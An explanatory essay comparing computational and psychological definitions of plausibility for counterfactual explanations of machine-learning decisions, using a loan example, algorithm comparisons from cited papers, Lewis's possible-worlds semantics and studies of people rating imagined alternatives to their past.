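# Computational and psychological plausibility of explanations: where the two definitions diverge

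## Two meanings of a plausible explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have had to differ for a model to give another output. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, for example, the explanation might be that the applicant would have got the loan with a thousand euros more income. The explanation compares the factual input, which is the case the model judged, with an altered case on the other side of the decision boundary, the line in the space of inputs where the model's output changes. It does not describe the software's inner workings. The appeal is partly practical, because the applicant learns what to change, and partly psychological. People tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they imagine alternatives to the past without prompting, especially when something has gone badly.

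A refused application has endlessly many counterfactuals. The applicant could have had a higher income, larger savings, or some mixture of the two, and a program that explains the refusal has to choose one. Researchers usually want the chosen counterfactual to be plausible. Computer scientists tend to mean that the altered case resembles the data, while psychologists tend to mean that a person finds it believable.

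### A loan example

Suppose a bank approves a loan if income + 2 × savings is at least 40, with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 2, written (30, 2), scores 34, so the bank rejects the application.

The closest counterfactual is the input that changes the output while differing least from the factual input. We measure this difference as straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in income and savings. The shortest path to the decision boundary then meets it at a right angle, which here means adding two euros of savings for every euro of income. The applicant is 6 points short, so the path adds 1.2 to income and 2.4 to savings, ending at (31.2, 4.4). This point scores exactly 40 and is 2.68 from the applicant's original position.

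Perhaps no customer has ever had the figures (31.2, 4.4). A program could instead search the bank's records for the nearest customer whose loan was approved. Suppose it finds one with the figures (33, 5), who scored 43. This customer is at a distance of 4.24 from the applicant, so the explanation describes a bigger change, but it describes a real person. It has computational plausibility, which means that the counterfactual belongs to the data the model learned from or is probable under that data. The figures (31.2, 4.4) would fail the first test, but they could pass the second if many customers have similar figures.

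The extra distance gives some protection against meaningless counterfactuals. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with two rooms but meaningless. They also show two counterfactuals for a recording of brain activity. One is synthetic and lies at distance 3.88 from the original, but a spike makes it out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from. The other is a real recording from the dataset, at distance 38.29. Keane, Kenny and colleagues doubt that users would find either plausible, so taking a counterfactual from the dataset apparently isn't enough to make it plausible.

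Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, distinguish computational plausibility from psychological plausibility, which is how believable a person finds it that things could have been as the counterfactual says. They expected computationally plausible counterfactuals to help people learn how an unfamiliar system works, but people in their experiment learned more from the closest counterfactuals. One explanation they offered was that people may have found the closest ones more plausible. They called the gap between the two definitions "little-considered". Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, cite this gap as a reason to check computed measures against human judgement.

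### Loose usage on both sides

Neither field has one settled definition of plausibility. Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 methods for computing counterfactual explanations and found at least four ideas of what makes the result plausible. Some researchers want the counterfactual to lie close to the factual input and the decision boundary. Others want it to change the right features, such as ones a person can act on, to match the distribution of the data, or to come directly from the training data. So by the closeness definition, which some computer scientists use, (31.2, 4.4) is more plausible than the customer on record. Keane and colleagues add that most of these claims rest on intuition, and that researchers had tested only 21% of the methods on users.

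Later work has not narrowed things much. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) counts a counterfactual as plausible if its feature values lie within the data distribution and are not outliers. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) requires "a possible state of being", which sounds similar but concerns what can exist in the world, and a dataset may well lack cases that could exist. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) mentions numerous further formulations, among them a causal one. (If income affects savings, a counterfactual that raises income and leaves savings alone may describe nobody's likely future, however ordinary the two numbers look.)

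Liedeker and colleagues' study uses "plausibility" in both senses. They measure it computationally with an "oracle score", the product of the probabilities that two separately trained classifiers assign to the counterfactual belonging to the desired class. They also ask participants whether the explanation is plausible, with four answers from "definitely yes" to "definitely no" and the option of not knowing. There is no reason in principle why the oracle score should track those answers. Their other measures do preserve the distinction made in the loan example. Proximity is the distance from the counterfactual to the factual input, and closeness is the counterfactual's average distance to the five nearest cases in the training data.

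Psychologists have their own pile of meanings. Keane and colleagues concede in a footnote that psychology does not understand the concept well, and Kuhl and colleagues list several partly overlapping senses:

- Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky treated a hypothetical event as plausible if it is easy to imagine. In their best-known example two passengers miss their flights, one by thirty minutes and the other by five. People expect the second passenger to feel more regret, supposedly because it is easier to picture that passenger catching the plane.
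- The philosopher David Lewis held that we assess a counterfactual by looking to possible worlds that differ minimally from the actual one. Psychologists have turned this into a hypothesis about what people find plausible.
- Many researchers use "plausible" as a synonym for "likely".
- Louise Connell and Mark Keane tie plausibility to fit with what a person already knows about the domain.

The definition of plausibility as ease of imagining now looks weaker. *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty* (Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard, 2026) reports three experiments in which people imagined alternatives to events in their own past. Plausibility was related to difficulty in the first experiment, but the paper concludes overall that plausibility does not depend on how difficult the alternative feels to imagine.

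Much of the confusion comes from mixing up what plausibility is with what produces it. Experimenters can measure psychological plausibility without a theory of its causes by asking people to rate it. In *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) had people imagine better or worse versions of events they remembered and rate each version from 1 (very implausible) to 7 (very plausible). Such ratings are about as direct a measure of psychological plausibility as anyone has. Similarity, likelihood, ease of imagining and fit with knowledge are competing or complementary hypotheses about why a rating is high or low. Kuhl and colleagues sometimes blur the distinction between plausibility and its causes, as when they write of psychological plausibility "as comparative similarity". The claim that people find closer alternatives more believable is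 worth testing because it could be false, but defining plausibility as similarity would make it true automatically.

The two fields' definitions also overlap. A psychologist who equates plausible with likely has a similar view to a programmer who looks for counterfactuals in dense regions of the data. The main difference is that the psychologist judges likelihood by a person's experience and the programmer judges it by a dataset, and what is common in one may be rare in the other.

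### Similar to what?

Comparative similarity ranks alternatives by how much each resembles a reference case, usually what actually happened. In the loan example, the reference case is the factual input, (30, 2). The closest counterfactual always ranks first, because it is by definition the nearest point to that input that the bank would approve. Restricting the search to real customers can never produce a nearer one. If believability depended only on similarity to the factual input, every constraint that moved the counterfactual further from that input would make it less believable.

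But suppose the applicant already believes that only income counts. She then expects to be told that she would have got the loan with an income of 36 and her current savings (36, 2). That input scores 40, so she is right that it would have been enough, but she is wrong about the rule. Her alternative is at distance 6 from the factual input, further than either of the others. The two explanations now compare as follows.

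| Explanation | Distance from the factual input (30, 2) | Distance from her expectation (36, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual (31.2, 4.4) | 2.68 | 5.37 |
| Nearest approved customer on record (33, 5) | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The closest counterfactual is more similar to the factual input than the customer on record is. But the customer on record, which the program took from the data, is closer to what she expected, even though the program had no information about her beliefs. The closest counterfactual would require her to more than double her savings and barely involves income, which might seem bizarre to someone who thinks savings are irrelevant.

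The two comparisons also disagree if distance is measured by adding up the changes in income and savings instead of by a straight line. The same two explanations are then 3.6 and 6 from the factual input, and 7.2 and 6 from the expectation. The closest counterfactual under this measure would be a different point, (30, 5), which is even further from what she expected. The disagreement does depend on how far her expectation is from her actual situation. If she had thought that an income of 33 would be enough, with savings still at 2, both explanations would be a straight-line distance of 3 from her expectation. For any expected income between 30 and 33, the closest counterfactual would be nearer than the other explanation to both the factual input and her expectation. So the two comparisons often agree, and an experiment can tell them apart only if people's expectations are some way off from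 the facts.

"Similarity" is therefore ambiguous without a stated reference point. Kuhl and colleagues compare the counterfactual with the user's own input, and link this to Lewis's worlds that differ minimally from reality. It would take separate evidence to show that people compare a counterfactual with their expectations, meaning what they believed before seeing the explanation about how such cases normally go. Kuhl and colleagues' experiment on feeding imaginary aliens is not an obvious source of that evidence, because they chose the task partly so that differences in prior knowledge would matter less.

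The psychological literature gives some support to both reference points and does not always separate them. Stanley and colleagues asked how similar each imagined event was to the actual memory, and *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility* (De Brigard, Henne and Stanley, 2021) also used the actual world as the standard. But in Stanley and colleagues' description of the theory of mental models, people compare an alternative with a mental template of what they think is "true or normal". These differ for the loan applicant, whose true values are (30, 2) but who thinks something like (36, 2) is normal for people who get loans.

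What is normal seems to affect which alternatives people imagine. De Brigard (2025), in *Counterfactual Thinking*, recounts that someone who has an accident after taking an unusual route home is more likely to think "if only I had taken my usual route" than to alter some ordinary part of the day. The imagined alternative restores what the person would have expected. This is evidence about which alternatives come to mind, but it doesn't show that people find an alternative more believable the closer it is to their expectations.

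A third candidate is similarity to events a person knows have happened. In *Possibility Judgments May Depend on Assessments of Similarity to Known Events*, Goulding and Friedman had people rate 80 events, from ordinary to impossible, either for whether they were possible or for whether they resembled events the person knew had happened. The average ratings were strongly correlated. In the loan case, the applicant would compare a counterfactual with all the borrowers they have heard of, which is probably the nearest thing a person has to a training set. If people judge counterfactuals this way, computational and psychological plausibility could agree fairly well whenever the applicant's acquaintances resemble the bank's customers.

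### Plausible versus faithful

In work on language models, "plausible" has another meaning, which is easy to confuse with psychological plausibility because it also concerns what people believe. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, used it for how convincing an explanation is to humans, and contrasted it with "faithful", meaning true to how the model reached its output. They took both terms from earlier work and argued that researchers often confused them. They worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the software made the prediction. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) use the word in the same way in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They argue that the explanations language models write of their own decisions are highly plausible but questionably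 faithful, and that people may more readily accept explanations that match their expectations. Plausibility in this sense is about whether an explanation convinces people as an account of the model's decision, whereas psychological plausibility, as Kuhl and colleagues use it, is about whether the altered case could have happened. Both loan explanations are true of the bank's rule, and the applicant could check either by applying again with the new figures, so she can find one hard to believe even though neither misleads her about the bank.

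## How algorithms make a counterfactual plausible

The bank's rule in the loan example was a straight line, so finding the closest counterfactual took only some geometry. A neural network's decision boundary has no such convenient shape, and a program has to search by trying candidates and improving them. Most programs minimise some version of an expression that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*:

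λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the factual input, x′ is a candidate, f(x′) is the model's output, and y′ is the desired output. The first term, the prediction loss, is zero when f(x′) equals y′ and grows with the square of the error. The second term is the candidate's distance from the factual input. The weight λ sets how much the prediction loss counts relative to the distance. The program finds the x′ with the lowest total, then raises λ and searches again until the solution is good enough.

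A case with one feature shows why λ has to rise. Suppose the output equals the feature, the factual value is 0, the desired output is 1, and distance is the size of the change. For any λ above 0.5, the lowest total is at 1 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.95 for λ = 10 and 0.995 for λ = 100. With a low λ, the counterfactual with the lowest total falls well short of the desired output. Many later papers, including the one by Kuhl and colleagues, attach the weight to the distance instead. The trade-off is the same, but a larger weight keeps the counterfactual nearer to the factual input.

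The distance d must also account for features having different units. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between its values and their median, and add up the results. A large change in a feature that varies a lot in the data can therefore add little to the distance. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps explanations short.

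Researchers tested several distance measures on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 or 1. For five students, they asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be average. Plain squared distance gave race values such as 0.9 and −0.4. Restricting race to 0 or 1 made some grade averages absurd instead. One student's average went from 2.7 to 8.4, and another student got −1.6. With a weighted distance, all five grade averages stayed the same, and the first student's explanation was an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3. A sensible distance measure can therefore remove some absurd values even without a plausibility constraint. This also means that "closest" already depends on the data to some extent.

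### Close but not possible

The expression does not account for whether a case like x′ could exist. This matters most for images, where many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and sums the results. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the right direction shifts the total by about 1.57, though a person would probably see no difference. Researchers call an image an adversarial example when a change too slight to notice alters the model's output. Wachter and colleagues describe the smallest such change as "a counterfactual by a different name". They warn that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is.

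Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They took a handwritten nine and used Wachter and colleagues' method to find a counterfactual that their classifier would label as a seven. The result looked almost exactly like the original, but the classifier gave a very high probability that it was a seven.

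It is harder to say how common the problem is. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) write in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* that up to 30% of explanations could be out-of-distribution in some domains. They cite *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), which measured a slightly different problem, unjustified counterfactuals. A counterfactual is unjustified if it is isolated from the correctly classified training cases of its class, meaning that no continuous path connects it to one of them without crossing the decision boundary.

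Laugel and colleagues sampled points around each test case, out to the distance of the nearest correctly classified training case from another class. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, an average of 26.6% of the samples that changed the output were unjustified, compared with 16% or less on the other datasets. Between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. When the researchers ran three existing methods on the riskiest cases, up to 37% of the resulting counterfactuals were unjustified.

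These numbers are around 30%, but an unjustified counterfactual needn't be out-of-distribution. A pocket can lie in the middle of dense data, and a point far from the data can still have a clear path back to the data. I would treat the 30% figure as a rough indication of a related risk, which varies a lot with the dataset and the model.

### Restricting the search

Kuhl and colleagues write the usual remedy as the same minimisation with one added condition, x′ ∈ P, where P is the set of all plausible counterfactuals. The notation doesn't define "plausible", so the result depends on how a programmer fills P. Some programs penalise implausible candidates instead of excluding them, so an implausible candidate can still be chosen if it is sufficiently closer to the original input than the plausible ones.

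The simplest choice for P is the training data, as in the work of Kuhl and colleagues. Every counterfactual is then a case on record, like the approved customer in the loan example. FACE, a method by Poyiadzi and colleagues, also uses training records, but it links neighbouring ones and searches for a chain from the factual input to the counterfactual, so that a person could in principle move between them in small steps. The sparser the data, the farther the counterfactual may be from the input, because it has to be an existing record.

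A counterfactual can be a real record without being especially probable under the data distribution. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) compares FACE with other methods. On a dataset of borrowers, FACE's counterfactuals were about 15 units from the factual input and changed 8.4 features on average, compared with 5.9 units and 2.1 features for a search that mainly minimised distance. Despite the extra distance, FACE's counterfactuals were no more probable under the paper's estimate of the data distribution.

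Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, allow cases that nobody has recorded, provided they lie where the data are dense. Their program minimises distance subject to two conditions: the model must give the desired output, and the estimated density of the target class at x′ must be at least δ. They estimate density with a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The full mixture is awkward to optimise, so at each point they use only the cloud with the highest density there. This never exceeds the density of the whole mixture, so a point that passes the approximate test also passes the exact one. For a single cloud with centre μ and covariance matrix Σ, the condition is

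(x′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − μ) + c ≤ −2 log δ

where c is a constant for that cloud. The points that satisfy it form an ellipsoid, so P is a collection of ellipsoids. The program finds the nearest valid point in each one and keeps the nearest of all. For simple models such as linear classifiers, each of these searches is a convex problem, which a computer can solve quickly without getting stuck on a merely local best answer.

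The method guarantees a minimum *estimated* density, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. Artelt and Hammer set δ to the median density of the training cases in the target class, a demanding standard that about half of the real members of the class would fail. The medians below are for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes.

| Dataset | Distance, no constraint | Distance, with constraint | Log-density, no constraint | Log-density, with constraint |
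|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 1.80 | 4.06 | −34.55 | −0.75 |
| Wine | 5.19 | 49.59 | −82.31 | −37.58 |
| House prices | 5.0 | 9.54 | −39.51 | −38.12 |

For the flowers, distance roughly doubled and density rose enormously. For house prices, distance nearly doubled, but density rose only about fourfold. The wine counterfactuals ended up almost ten times as far away. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals by design, yet in the first row a close relative of it produced counterfactuals in almost empty regions, which also bears on the 30% figure.

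Recent papers still use density constraints. *CounterFlow* (2026) adopts Artelt and Hammer's definition for images and approximates it with flow matching, a technique for generating samples that resemble the data. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses the density of the target class, because a region that is dense overall may be full of cases from the class the user wants to leave. It also notes that a high density threshold can move the counterfactual farther from the original case or leave no reachable counterfactual.

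Other recent methods use the local outlier factor. This divides the density around each of a point's k nearest neighbours by the density around the point itself, and averages the ratios. A value near 1 means that the point is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a much larger value means that it is more isolated. *ACE* (2025) typically discards any candidate with a value of 1.5 or more. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) multiplies a score based on the local outlier factor by scores for changing the output, staying close and altering few features. Each score has an exponent between 0 and 1, and an exponent of 0 for plausibility switches that criterion off. Because the local outlier factor is relative, a point in a sparse region can pass if its neighbours are equally isolated, whereas a density threshold would reject it.

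In *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2021) describe another P, in which every counterfactual is a weighted mixture of given prototypes, meaning typical members of a class. The density guarantee still holds only if every such mixture lies in a dense enough region. If two prototypes lie on either side of a gap in the data, a mixture of them may land in the gap.

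### Autoencoders and likelihoods

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. An autoencoder trained on images of digits should rebuild digits well and most other images badly. The difference between an image and its rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, is therefore a rough test of whether the image resembles the training data.

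Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, add an autoencoder's reconstruction error to the loss they minimise, which discourages implausible counterfactuals. Artelt and Hammer find the approach promising, but object that it doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual will be plausible, or even that it will be valid, meaning that it changes the output. It also needs a lot of tuning and a good autoencoder, which is hard to build from little data. According to *Semi-supervised counterfactual explanations* (2023), Van Looveren and Klaise showed that a counterfactual could lie within the data distribution and still be hard to interpret, so they added another term that pulls the counterfactual's encoding towards a prototype of the target class.

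Some programs, such as REVISE by Joshi and colleagues, search among the autoencoder's codes, so that every candidate is something the autoencoder can produce. REVISE can produce realistic images if the autoencoder is good, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the result may be quite unlike the factual input. They cite a failure rate of 22% on handwritten digits. In Němeček and colleagues' tests on borrowers, a related method's counterfactuals were an average distance of 18.0 from the factual input, about three times as far as those from the search that mainly minimised distance.

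Němeček and colleagues' method, LiCE, gets its likelihoods from a sum-product network, which computes the probability of a case by alternating two operations. A product node multiplies the probabilities of separate groups of features, and a sum node takes a weighted average over different subpopulations. Suppose 70% of borrowers belong to a group in which 60% have high incomes and 50% own a home, while in the other group the figures are 10% and 20%. If income and ownership are independent within each group, the probability that a borrower has a high income and owns a home is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.216. A real network has many such layers and learns its groups and weights from the data. Unlike Gaussian mixtures, it also handles categorical features such as home ownership.

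LiCE uses a solver that, given enough time, can find the best answer and prove that it is the best. LiCE can either reward likelihood or require a minimum likelihood, which Němeček and colleagues set at the median for the training cases. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average distance and the second is the average negative log-likelihood (lower means more probable).

| Dataset | Mainly distance | Likelihood rewarded | Likelihood required |
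|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit (borrowers) | 5.9 / 27.9 | 5.9 / 25.6 | 11.0 / 18.3 |
| Adult (personal incomes) | 5.8 / 17.8 | 5.6 / 18.1 | 9.7 / 12.9 |
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 4.4 / 43.6 | 4.4 / 28.8 | 4.4 / 29.9 |

Requiring a minimum likelihood added a lot of distance on the first two datasets but none on the third, where much more probable counterfactuals were apparently available at the same distance. So computational plausibility doesn't always add distance. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the "mainly distance" search picked the most probable of up to ten solutions, so its counterfactuals weren't always the closest. On the first dataset, the solver also often ran out of time in the strictest version and found an answer for only 60% of people, so that version's average covers a different group.

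### Three readings of plausibility

Delaney and colleagues sort the methods by what their designers think makes a counterfactual plausible: proximity, representativeness or prototypicality. Methods based on proximity treat a counterfactual as plausible if it is close to the original input, as measured by the two distances from the loan example, the summed changes (L1) and the straight line (L2). Wachter and colleagues' method should do very well by these metrics, even when it produces a nine that the classifier labels as a seven, so that nine would count as plausible under this definition.

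Representativeness means belonging to the data distribution. Delaney and colleagues measure it partly with the local outlier factor, using ten neighbours and a reversed scale on which higher is better. They also use IM1, a metric from Van Looveren and Klaise that needs two autoencoders, one trained only on the target class and one trained only on the original class. IM1 is the first autoencoder's squared reconstruction error divided by the second's, so a low value suggests the counterfactual looks more like the target class.

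In Van Looveren and Klaise's example, the program turns a five into a three. An unconvincing three has an IM1 of 1.81 and a better one has 1.04. Even the better score is above 1, so the autoencoder for fives still rebuilds that image slightly more accurately than the one for threes. Because IM1 is a ratio, an image that neither autoencoder can rebuild may get a good score. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) shows with an example that IM1 can mislead for a single image, and recommends using it only to compare averages over many. The paper also says that methods can score better on a companion metric, IM2, by removing information from the image.

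Delaney and colleagues use two further metrics for representativeness. For the first, they train a simple classifier on a batch of counterfactuals and test it on real images. For the second, Monte Carlo dropout, they run the original classifier on a counterfactual many times with random parts switched off, and treat stable predictions as a sign that the counterfactual is well grounded in the data.

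Prototypicality is a stronger requirement, because an oddly written seven may belong to the data without being typical. Delaney and colleagues choose prototypes with MMD-Critic, which searches for a small set of cases whose distribution matches that of the whole class. They then use Grad-Cos to measure how similar each counterfactual is to these prototypes. Grad-Cos treats two images as similar if they would push the classifier's weights in similar directions during training.

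Not every metric fits neatly under one reading. Altmeyer and colleagues measure implausibility as the average distance from the counterfactual to a sample of real cases in the target class. This favours central positions, which resembles prototypicality, but if the class consists of two equal clusters, a point in the empty space midway between them scores at least as well as the centre of either.

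### Describing the data or the model

Except for Monte Carlo dropout and Grad-Cos, these metrics depend on the data and the counterfactual, not on how the model reaches its output. Many of the methods above use the model only to confirm that the output changes. Artelt and Hammer proved that even this check is redundant if the classes never overlap and the classifier never makes a mistake, because the classifier must then give the desired output wherever the target class has a density of at least δ. The program could find the counterfactual from the data alone, and it would be the same for every perfect classifier. A weaker version of the theorem requires only that the classifier is right about the factual input and the nearest sufficiently dense point of the target class.

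Their experiments show something like this. On the flower data, the median distance without the constraint was 1.80 for softmax regression and 1.19 for a decision tree, but with the constraint it was 4.06 for both. On handwritten digits, the two models gave different counterfactuals without the constraint and nearly identical ones with it. The wine data didn't show this pattern, as the constrained distances were 49.59 and 66.92.

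A density constraint can remove important information from an explanation. For example, two classifiers might both sort flowers perfectly, one by petal length and the other by petal width. With a density constraint, both would probably get the same counterfactual, a flower with longer and wider petals. Each classifier would give that flower the other label, but the explanation wouldn't show which measurement mattered. The closest counterfactual would change only the measurement that the classifier uses.

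*CEL* (2026), a benchmark that compares methods on 18 datasets, relies slightly more on the model. It scores plausibility as log-density, but first labels the data with the model's predictions, so the model determines which cases count as the target class. The density still comes from the data.

Altmeyer and colleagues separate plausibility from faithfulness. They call a counterfactual plausible if it comes from the true distribution of the target class, and faithful if it comes from the distribution the model has learned for that class. To sample from the learned distribution, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the target class's score, adding some noise at each step. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples. Their method, ECCCo, minimises the prediction loss, the distance from the factual input and two other terms. One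 favours counterfactuals with a high raw score for the target class, and the other penalises those for which the model can't rule out other labels.

The results below are for California house prices. Each cell gives unfaithfulness, then implausibility, and lower is better for both. Joint energy models are networks that learn to generate realistic data as well as to classify it.

| Method | Ordinary networks | Joint energy models |
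|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 / 1.13 | 1.71 / 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 / 0.58 | 1.39 / 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 / 1.94 | 1.40 / 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful and the least plausible. REVISE's were by far the most plausible, but most of that plausibility came from the autoencoder, so a user might wrongly conclude that the networks had learned what houses in each price class are like. For the joint energy models, both methods did well on both measures. Plausible counterfactuals are thus better evidence about a model if their plausibility doesn't come from something other than that model.

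ECCCo leads in faithfulness partly because it minimises a quantity closely related to the one that defines the metric. A more basic problem is that the learned distribution depends on the raw score for the target class, whereas a classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same amount to every class's score for a given input leaves the prediction unchanged, but if that amount varies between inputs, the learned distribution changes. Two classifiers could therefore make the same prediction on every input and still have different faithful counterfactuals.

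## Plausibility as similarity to what actually happened

A density constraint often moves a counterfactual further from what happened. If people judge alternatives by how close they are to what happened, this may make the counterfactual harder to believe. Psychologists adapted the hypothesis that people judge this way from David Lewis, who was instead trying to explain what makes a sentence of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case" true.

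### Lewis's truth condition

Philosophers call a complete way things could have been a possible world. The actual world is one of these. Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) opens with the example "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". Lewis takes this to mean roughly that kangaroos topple over in every world where they have no tails and which otherwise resembles ours as much as that allows. Worlds with tailless kangaroos and hardly any gravity don't count, because they differ from ours more than the missing tails require.

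Evaluating a counterfactual requires an ordering of worlds by their similarity to the actual one. A 1973 paper reprinted in Lewis's *Philosophical Papers Volume II* explains why it isn't enough to fix one set of worlds in advance and check whether C holds at every A-world in the set. Suppose that if Albert had come to the party, he would not have brought Betty, and that if he had come and brought Betty, Carl would not have stayed. Both sentences can be true and informative. But if the first is true of a fixed set, no world in the set has Albert arriving with Betty. The second sentence is then true by default, and so is the claim that Carl *would* have stayed. An ordering avoids this problem because we can consider less similar worlds when the supposition is more far-fetched.

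We can't hold everything else fixed, either. If Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon, there would have been no sound of splashing oars, and something about his ambitions or his orders would probably have been different too. Finding the closest world in which A is true therefore means weighing many similarities and differences against each other.

Robert Stalnaker, another philosopher, had already proposed checking C at the single closest A-world. Lewis objected that there may not be exactly one. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they could both have been French or both Italian, and perhaps neither world is closer than the other. And if Lewis had been over 7 feet tall, there might be no closest world at all, because for any height above 7 feet there is a smaller one that is nearer to his actual height. Lewis's own condition doesn't require a closest world. It makes the counterfactual,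 written A □→ C, true if and only if

some world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

(The counterfactual is also trivially true if A is impossible.) Lewis expresses the same idea through comparative possibility. A is more possible than B, written A ≺ B, if some A-world is closer to the actual world than any B-world is. The truth condition then becomes

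A □→ C = ◇A ⊃ (AC ≺ A¬C)

or in words, if A is possible at all, then A with C is more possible than A without C.

The loan example can serve as a toy version, with inputs in place of worlds and straight-line distance in place of similarity. If income stays at 30, the nearest approved input is (30, 5), at distance 3. If savings stay at 2, it is (36, 2), at distance 6. Approval through savings alone is therefore more possible than approval through income alone. Also, if the bank had approved the application, the applicant's savings would have been higher, because the nearest approved input overall, (31.2, 4.4), is at distance 2.68, and every approved input without higher savings is at distance 6 or more.

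These results depend on counting a euro of savings the same as a euro of income. In *Ordering Semantics*, Lewis (1981) allows people's attitudes and the context to make some facts count for more than others. If a euro of savings counted three times as much as a euro of income, the two routes would be at distances 9 and 6, and approval through income alone would be more possible.

### From truth to believability

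A counterfactual can be true on this account even though its supposition is hard to believe. If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over, but hardly anyone thinks they might easily have had none. Psychological plausibility concerns the supposition itself. Comparative possibility is more like psychological plausibility because it ranks suppositions against each other, but its definition refers only to the closeness of worlds, not to what people feel about them.

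Stanley and colleagues begin their abstract by attributing to Lewis the claim that people estimate plausibility by comparing worlds, but then concede that he didn't develop comparative similarity as a psychological construct. They hypothesize that people actually do something like what Lewis described when they judge an alternative. Either this hypothesis or Lewis's account of when counterfactuals are true could be right even if the other is wrong.

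An alternative can be very similar to reality without being probable. If your lottery ticket missed the jackpot by one digit, a world where you won is very similar to the actual one, but your ticket had no better chance of winning than any other. Some psychologists have borrowed from Lewis less carefully. *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* (2015), a review, treats the "nearest possible world" as a constraint on counterfactual thought and concludes that an alternative that deviates only a little from reality is "therefore probable".

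### Ratings of imagined pasts

Stanley and colleagues recruited 49 people, mostly in their early twenties, and analysed the data from 44, because computers failed for three participants and two misunderstood the instructions. In the first of three sessions, each participant described 17 good and 17 bad events from the past five years and gave each event a title and a location. A week later, participants saw the title and location of each memory under the word "Better" or "Worse" and had 12.5 seconds to imagine the event turning out that way. For a memory of tripping over a backpack in a chemistry lecture, the better version was jumping over it successfully. For a memory of getting a good grade in calculus, the worse version was being accused of cheating.

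The next day, the participants imagined the alternatives again and rated each one on seven-point scales for plausibility, similarity to the actual memory, ease of imagining, and novelty (how sure they were that they had never imagined it outside the laboratory). The table shows how strongly the other ratings correlated with plausibility.

| | Worse alternatives | Better alternatives |
|---|---|---|
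| Similarity to the memory | 0.417 | 0.413 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.149 | 0.217 |
| Novelty | not significant | −0.266 |
| Variance in plausibility that the fitted model explains | 18% | 24% |

Similarity was clearly the best of the three predictors. Alone, it accounts for about 17% of the variance in plausibility (its correlation squared), so adding ease of imagining to the model for worse alternatives contributed almost nothing. The model for better alternatives also included novelty, which seems to have contributed most of the increase to 24%. Both models left more than three quarters of the variance unexplained. Single ratings on a seven-point scale are too noisy for any theory to explain all of it, but other influences could explain much of what remains.

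The averages also indicate that large differences in similarity don't always bring differences in plausibility. When people imagined good events going even better, they gave the alternatives an average similarity of 3.99, compared with 2.72 when they imagined good events going worse. According to the fitted models, a gap of that size should go with a difference of about half a point in plausibility. The actual plausibility averages were 4.31 and 4.23, and the researchers found no significant effect. Perhaps something else about the worse alternatives made up for their lower similarity.

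The correlation may also be partly a statistical artefact, because the analysis pooled roughly 650 ratings for each kind of alternative from only 44 people. If some people use the upper end of every scale, the pooled ratings will correlate even if the judgements are unrelated. But this can't fully explain the result, because it should also have produced a strong correlation between similarity and ease of imagining, and those correlations were only between 0.09 and 0.24.

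Stanley and colleagues' result for novelty means that people found better alternatives less plausible if they had imagined them before. In *Coming to Grips With the Past*, De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had found that repeatedly imagining an alternative made it less plausible, whether it was better or worse than the memory. One explanation, which supports the similarity hypothesis, is that an alternative may at first seem almost identical to the memory, and imagining it again gives people time to notice the differences. Stanley and colleagues suggest another explanation for their own result, which is that people who come to see a better outcome as implausible have less to regret. This would explain why they found the effect only for better alternatives, though they call the question open.

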